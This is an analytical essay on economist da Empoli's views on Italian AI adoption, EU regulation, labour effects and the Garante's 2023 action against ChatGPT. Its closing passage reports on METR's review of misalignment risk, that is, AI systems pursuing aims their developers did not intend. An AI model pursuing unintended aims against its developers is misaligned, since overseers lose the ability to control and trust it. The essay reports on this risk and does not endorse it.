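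I-Com's finding on skills is more convincing, though its sample is weaker. With Piccola Industria, the small-business branch of the employers' federation Confindustria, the institute surveyed 156 small and medium-sized firms in 16 regions. Among those already using AI, 67.4% named skills as the main obstacle, and 34.8% named resistance to change. The published percentages fit a group of only 46 users, 31 of whom named skills. Even if those users had been chosen at random, the true share could be between about 54% and 81%, and they were not. The firms were also unusually advanced, since a third of them used AI, about four times the national rate. Still, the seven AI suppliers I-Com interviewed also named a lack of skills, along with managers who knew little about the tools.

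At the presentation, da Empoli said that Italy would miss its 2030 goals at the current pace. He called for incentives, training and support, above all for firms with fewer than 50 employees. The study also recommended incentives suited to software that firms rent as a service, which is how TeamSystem sells some of its products. Bellomarini and colleagues share his concern for firms that need guidance but advise against relying on subsidies that go to almost any firm that applies.

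### Does regulation hold firms back?

The investment gap that da Empoli described in 2020 is older than the AI Act. His figures were for 2018, three years before the Commission proposed the law and only months after the GDPR began to apply. European rules may have widened the gap since then, but they can't have created it. Caramitti and da Empoli report a similar argument from analysts who say the strict rules are too recent to explain Europe's weakness and blame the unfinished single market instead.

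There is some evidence that the law discourages firms from adopting AI. Caramitti and da Empoli reproduce a 2025 Eurostat survey of EU firms that had considered AI but did not use it, in which firms could give several reasons.

| Reason for not using AI | Share of these firms |
|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 71% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53% |
| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 49% |
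| Problems with the availability or quality of data | 44% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 41% |
| Costs that seem too high | 33% |

Skills come first, as da Empoli says, but more than half of these firms also had doubts about the law. The survey leaves out firms that never thought about AI, which probably have more basic problems. It also doesn't show which law the surveyed firms had doubts about. A firm could be unsure about the AI Act, the GDPR, copyright or who pays for a system's mistakes. A firm that finds the law unclear may also be satisfied with guidance and not want weaker rules. These answers support da Empoli's 2020 demand for clear rules better than they support a general case against regulation.

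Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, looked more closely at what companies find difficult. In September and October 2025, they held 15 interviews and a 15-person workshop with civil society groups and companies from banking, health care, manufacturing and other sectors. Most interviewees were broadly positive about the AI Act. Their biggest difficulty was its overlap with other EU laws. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with risk-management rules it already followed. BMW complained that the AI Act and the GDPR define biometric data differently.

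The same interviews contain the best evidence for da Empoli's warning that strict rules discourage innovation. Some companies deliberately limited or avoided high-risk AI, even when they lost business as a result, and some reported that customers had become more reluctant to buy. Small firms found compliance hardest, and interviewees saw customers turning to large providers because they assumed those providers' products were more likely to comply. The authors chose participants for their range of views, so the interviews show that these effects occur but can't establish how common they are. The EU has since delayed the high-risk rules and reduced some of the overlap through the Digital Omnibus, so some of these complaints may be out of date.

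Da Empoli and Gatto told Rusconi there was a real risk that companies would see the AI Act as a brake, whether or not it was one. A firm without a lawyer may give up on a project because it has heard the law is complicated, even if its planned use falls outside the high-risk rules. Better information could solve that problem without any change to the law.

Even real compliance costs are hard to judge, because some are waste and others are a deliberate result of the law. Caramitti and da Empoli cite estimates by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, that complying with the GDPR costs small and medium-sized firms up to €500,000 a year and large organisations up to €10 million, and that the law has made data about 20% more expensive for EU firms than for American ones. But they compare data protection to marine conservation, since nobody expects fishing to bring in as much money after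 a government protects part of the sea. The GDPR similarly requires companies to use no more personal data than they need. Their distinction between waste and deliberate cost also applies to the AI Act. If N26 has to document the same risk twice, the EU could drop the second file without reducing customers' protection. Testing hiring software for bias also costs companies money, but it protects job applicants, who would bear the harm if the EU removed the requirement.

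## What does he say about jobs, false fears and real risks?

Da Empoli's case for wider use of AI depends on the harm to workers being manageable. He thinks it will be manageable if employers train people and reorganise their work. He made the argument in 2023, in *L'economia di ChatGPT*, and in his evidence to the Labour Committee.

### The book on ChatGPT

Da Empoli wrote the book to oppose two attitudes. In the Bocconi University interview, he says some people overestimate generative AI so much that they expect machines to replace humans "with catastrophic results". Others trivialise it and point out its mistakes at every opportunity. He would rather start with the questions people should ask it and the answers they can expect. Before ChatGPT, mainly scientists and other experts used generative AI. He expected extremely far-reaching consequences now that anyone could use it.

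He also expected generative AI to have an impact faster than electricity or information technology did, because it doesn't require huge investment in infrastructure. A firm that rents a chatbot avoids that investment, but someone still has to build the data centres. L'Espresso (2026), in an article that quotes da Empoli, describes towns in Arizona and Pennsylvania that have opposed new data centres, partly over water use.

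When the interviewer asked whether productivity still matters as more products become intangible, da Empoli said it was still the basis of an efficient economy. He closely linked Italy's decline over the previous thirty years to stagnant productivity, which helps explain why he worries more about Italian firms using too little AI than too much. He mentioned social costs and distribution as matters for discussion, but higher productivity does not determine who receives the gains.

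His forecast for generative AI was cautious. He said it made up a fifth of the AI market and, according to growth estimates for the decade, would never exceed a third. It would reach a third by 2030 if it outgrew the rest of the market by only about 10% a year, which seems low for a technology he expected to spread so quickly. The forecast is hard to check because he did not name the estimates or define the market. If a bank added a chatbot to its fraud-detection software, for example, the product could be counted as generative AI or as other AI.

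In the interview, da Empoli plainly rejects only one fear, the prediction of catastrophic replacement. He was more specific about real risks in his evidence to the deputies, listing disinformation, deepfakes, threats to security and privacy, opaque decisions, unequal access to the technology and the automation of some work. He discussed only automation at length, because it was the subject of the inquiry.

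### His evidence on jobs

Da Empoli described two accounts of AI and work. In the optimistic one, AI helps people with their tasks and raises productivity, and job losses are limited, though some sectors go through painful changes. In the pessimistic one, it replaces workers on a massive scale, especially in routine intellectual work. He leaned towards the first and cited a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could raise labour productivity by 0.1% to 0.6% a year until 2040.

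He relied partly on a 2023 report by the International Labour Organization, which found that AI was more likely to change most jobs than to replace them entirely. A job consists of several tasks, so if software drafts an accountant's letters, someone still has to meet clients and answer for the accounts.

But a firm can cut jobs without automating any of them completely. Suppose ten translators each double their output with AI. If lower prices bring in twice as much work, all ten keep their jobs. If the work grows by only half, seven or eight are enough. Da Empoli took a similar account from the OECD, in which AI displaces some work, creates extra demand by raising productivity, and introduces entirely new tasks. The balance between these effects decides how many jobs remain, and he accepted that it could go either way.

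He relied mainly on surveys of employers for evidence on whether AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. In the World Economic Forum's 2023 survey, half of the organisations expected AI to create jobs and a quarter expected it to destroy them. Those figures count organisations regardless of size, so they don't measure the net effect on jobs. If two firms each hire ten people and a third dismisses a thousand, two thirds of the firms report growth even though 980 jobs are lost overall. Employers also have little basis for predicting the effects of a technology they have barely used, and some may not want to disclose redundancies in a questionnaire.

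Da Empoli called McKinsey's forecasts far from catastrophic. Only 8% of the organisations in its survey expected their workforce to shrink by more than a fifth, and 30% expected little or no change. He did not say how many of the other 62% expected smaller cuts. But he also reported that 54% expected generative AI to reduce their staff in service operations, the only business function in which a majority expected cuts.

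The OECD surveyed 5,300 workers as well as firms. Of the workers, 63% said AI had made their work more enjoyable, but three in five feared losing their jobs to it within ten years. People who worked with AI were especially worried. Da Empoli's explanation was that they knew more about its potential. The OECD carried out the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use. It also covered only people in work, so it left out anyone who was already unemployed because of AI.

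His Italian evidence was more limited. INAPP, a public research institute, found in 2022 that 1.2% of Italian firms had invested in AI. Those firms were slightly more inclined to seek highly skilled staff, and INAPP found no effect on demand for other workers. So few firms had invested that the finding is weak evidence of what happens when AI becomes common.

### People helped by machines

In his conclusions, da Empoli argued for comparing people helped by machines with people or machines working alone. He rejected the usual contest between people and machines because people's chances of winning it will gradually shrink. The priority, in his view, is to teach people to get the most out of AI. He thought success would depend less on technology than on how firms organise work and on workers' basic skills. He said employers should pay for this, with legal and financial support from the state,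 especially for small firms.

He cited David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, who suggested that generative AI could be the first kind of automation to reduce inequality. Because it works with language, it can imitate more advanced skills than earlier machines. Da Empoli added that the result depends on how people use it. If employers treat AI as a substitute for workers, unemployment may rise, or wages may fall as people compete with the cost of a machine. If they use it to help workers work better, he thought the transition would be manageable and the average worker would benefit.

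Da Empoli assumes that a person adds something to what the machine can do alone. But he expects machines to keep improving, and at some tasks they may become so good that a human partner only adds cost. Employers also will not necessarily choose the use of AI that is best for workers. A call centre that can save money by replacing its staff has a reason to do so, even if the country would be better off with trained staff using AI. Public money for training weakens that incentive a little, but he did not say what should happen where the money isn't enough.

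He told the deputies that "prompt engineering", the skill of asking an AI system the right question in the right way, now mattered much more than writing code. This skill may become less useful, because suppliers have good reason to make their products understand badly phrased questions. Knowing the work well enough to recognise a wrong answer should stay useful for longer.

### Young workers since 2023

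There is now some evidence of what has happened to jobs. Sacchi, Buzzelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed international research for Anitec-Assinform, an Italian technology industry association. According to L'Espresso, they report fewer openings and lower pay for junior workers in the United States and the United Kingdom.

In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).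 Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain at least part of the decline.

So far, da Empoli has been right to doubt predictions of mass replacement. The American and French results are a bigger problem for his remedy, which relies on employers to train workers, because employers can't train people they don't hire. A training subsidy for existing staff would not help a graduate who can't find a first job. If AI takes over the simple tasks that firms used to give beginners, fewer people will gain the experience they need to supervise it.

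In May 2026 he told L'Espresso that workers' fears of an indiscriminate advance of AI were partly justified, and that it was right to fight to stop AI from impoverishing people and communities. But he said that those who give up its benefits out of fear or ignorance will lose out anyway. Italian firms would become less competitive, he argued, and this would hurt the workers who now fear AI. That may prove true over a decade, but the Bank of Italy researchers have not yet found any systematic effect of adoption on firms' revenue per worker, so the harm from not adopting AI is still mostly a prediction.

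### The Garante and ChatGPT

Privacy, another of the risks da Empoli listed, had already led to Italy's best-known AI case. On 20 March 2023, a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Ten days later, the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Da Empoli is not known to have commented on the order at the time.

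The Garante accused OpenAI of failing to check users' ages and of having no legal basis for its "massive collection and storage of personal data", as the Taipei Times (2023) translated it. Under the GDPR, a company may use personal data only for one of a few reasons, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. OpenAI had trained its models on data about many people who had never used ChatGPT. The order restricted the use of data and did not mention banning the chatbot. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI had 20 days to reply and itself blocked access in Italy.

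Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists seven conditions OpenAI had to meet by 30 April for the restriction to be lifted. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training and let people in Italy object, whether or not they used ChatGPT. If ChatGPT produced false information about someone, OpenAI had to correct it or, where that was technically impossible, delete the person's data. It could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, only on consent or legitimate interest. Users in Italy also had to pass an age gate, although this only checked the age they declared.

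Two conditions had later deadlines. An information campaign in the Italian media was due by 15 May, and a plan for proper age verification was due by 31 May. The service reopened with more transparency and more rights for users, according to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Il Garante*.

The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had not reported the breach to the regulator, had not shown that it chose a legal basis before it began training, and had not met requirements on transparency, age checks and the media campaign. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

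The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled that decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had taken it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, but the Irish authority recognised its Irish subsidiary as one on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 European Data Protection Board opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The Garante had lawfully opened its sanctions case in January 2024 but should have passed it to Ireland the following month.

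The full judgment, which became available in May, shows that the court has not decided whether OpenAI broke the GDPR, because the judge did not examine the company's other objections. She also did not annul the 2023 restriction. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the ruling, wrongly described it as overturning the substance of the fine.

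The one-stop shop is meant to spare companies the conflicting national decisions that I-Com feared under the AI Act, but in this case it took effect halfway through an investigation, and the fine did not stand. The temporary order of 2023 did more for users, because OpenAI had to change its service before it could return to Italy.

### Severe risks

Da Empoli is not known to have commented on the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, or on whether AI could cause human extinction. His remark to the Bocconi interviewer about machines replacing humans may have been about jobs. The L'Espresso article opens with a young man who had called AI an existential threat and attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a petrol bomb. But it quotes da Empoli only on the economy and work.

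The risks he listed for the deputies come mostly from how people use AI and how firms adapt to it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has looked at misalignment, a different danger in which a system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It still called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

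If METR is right, the risk could rise as models become more capable, even if firms use them responsibly. Training workers and reorganising offices would not reduce it. The AI Act addresses this kind of risk by requiring tests of the most powerful models. Da Empoli's known comments on regulating such models are about the drawbacks of overly rigid rules.
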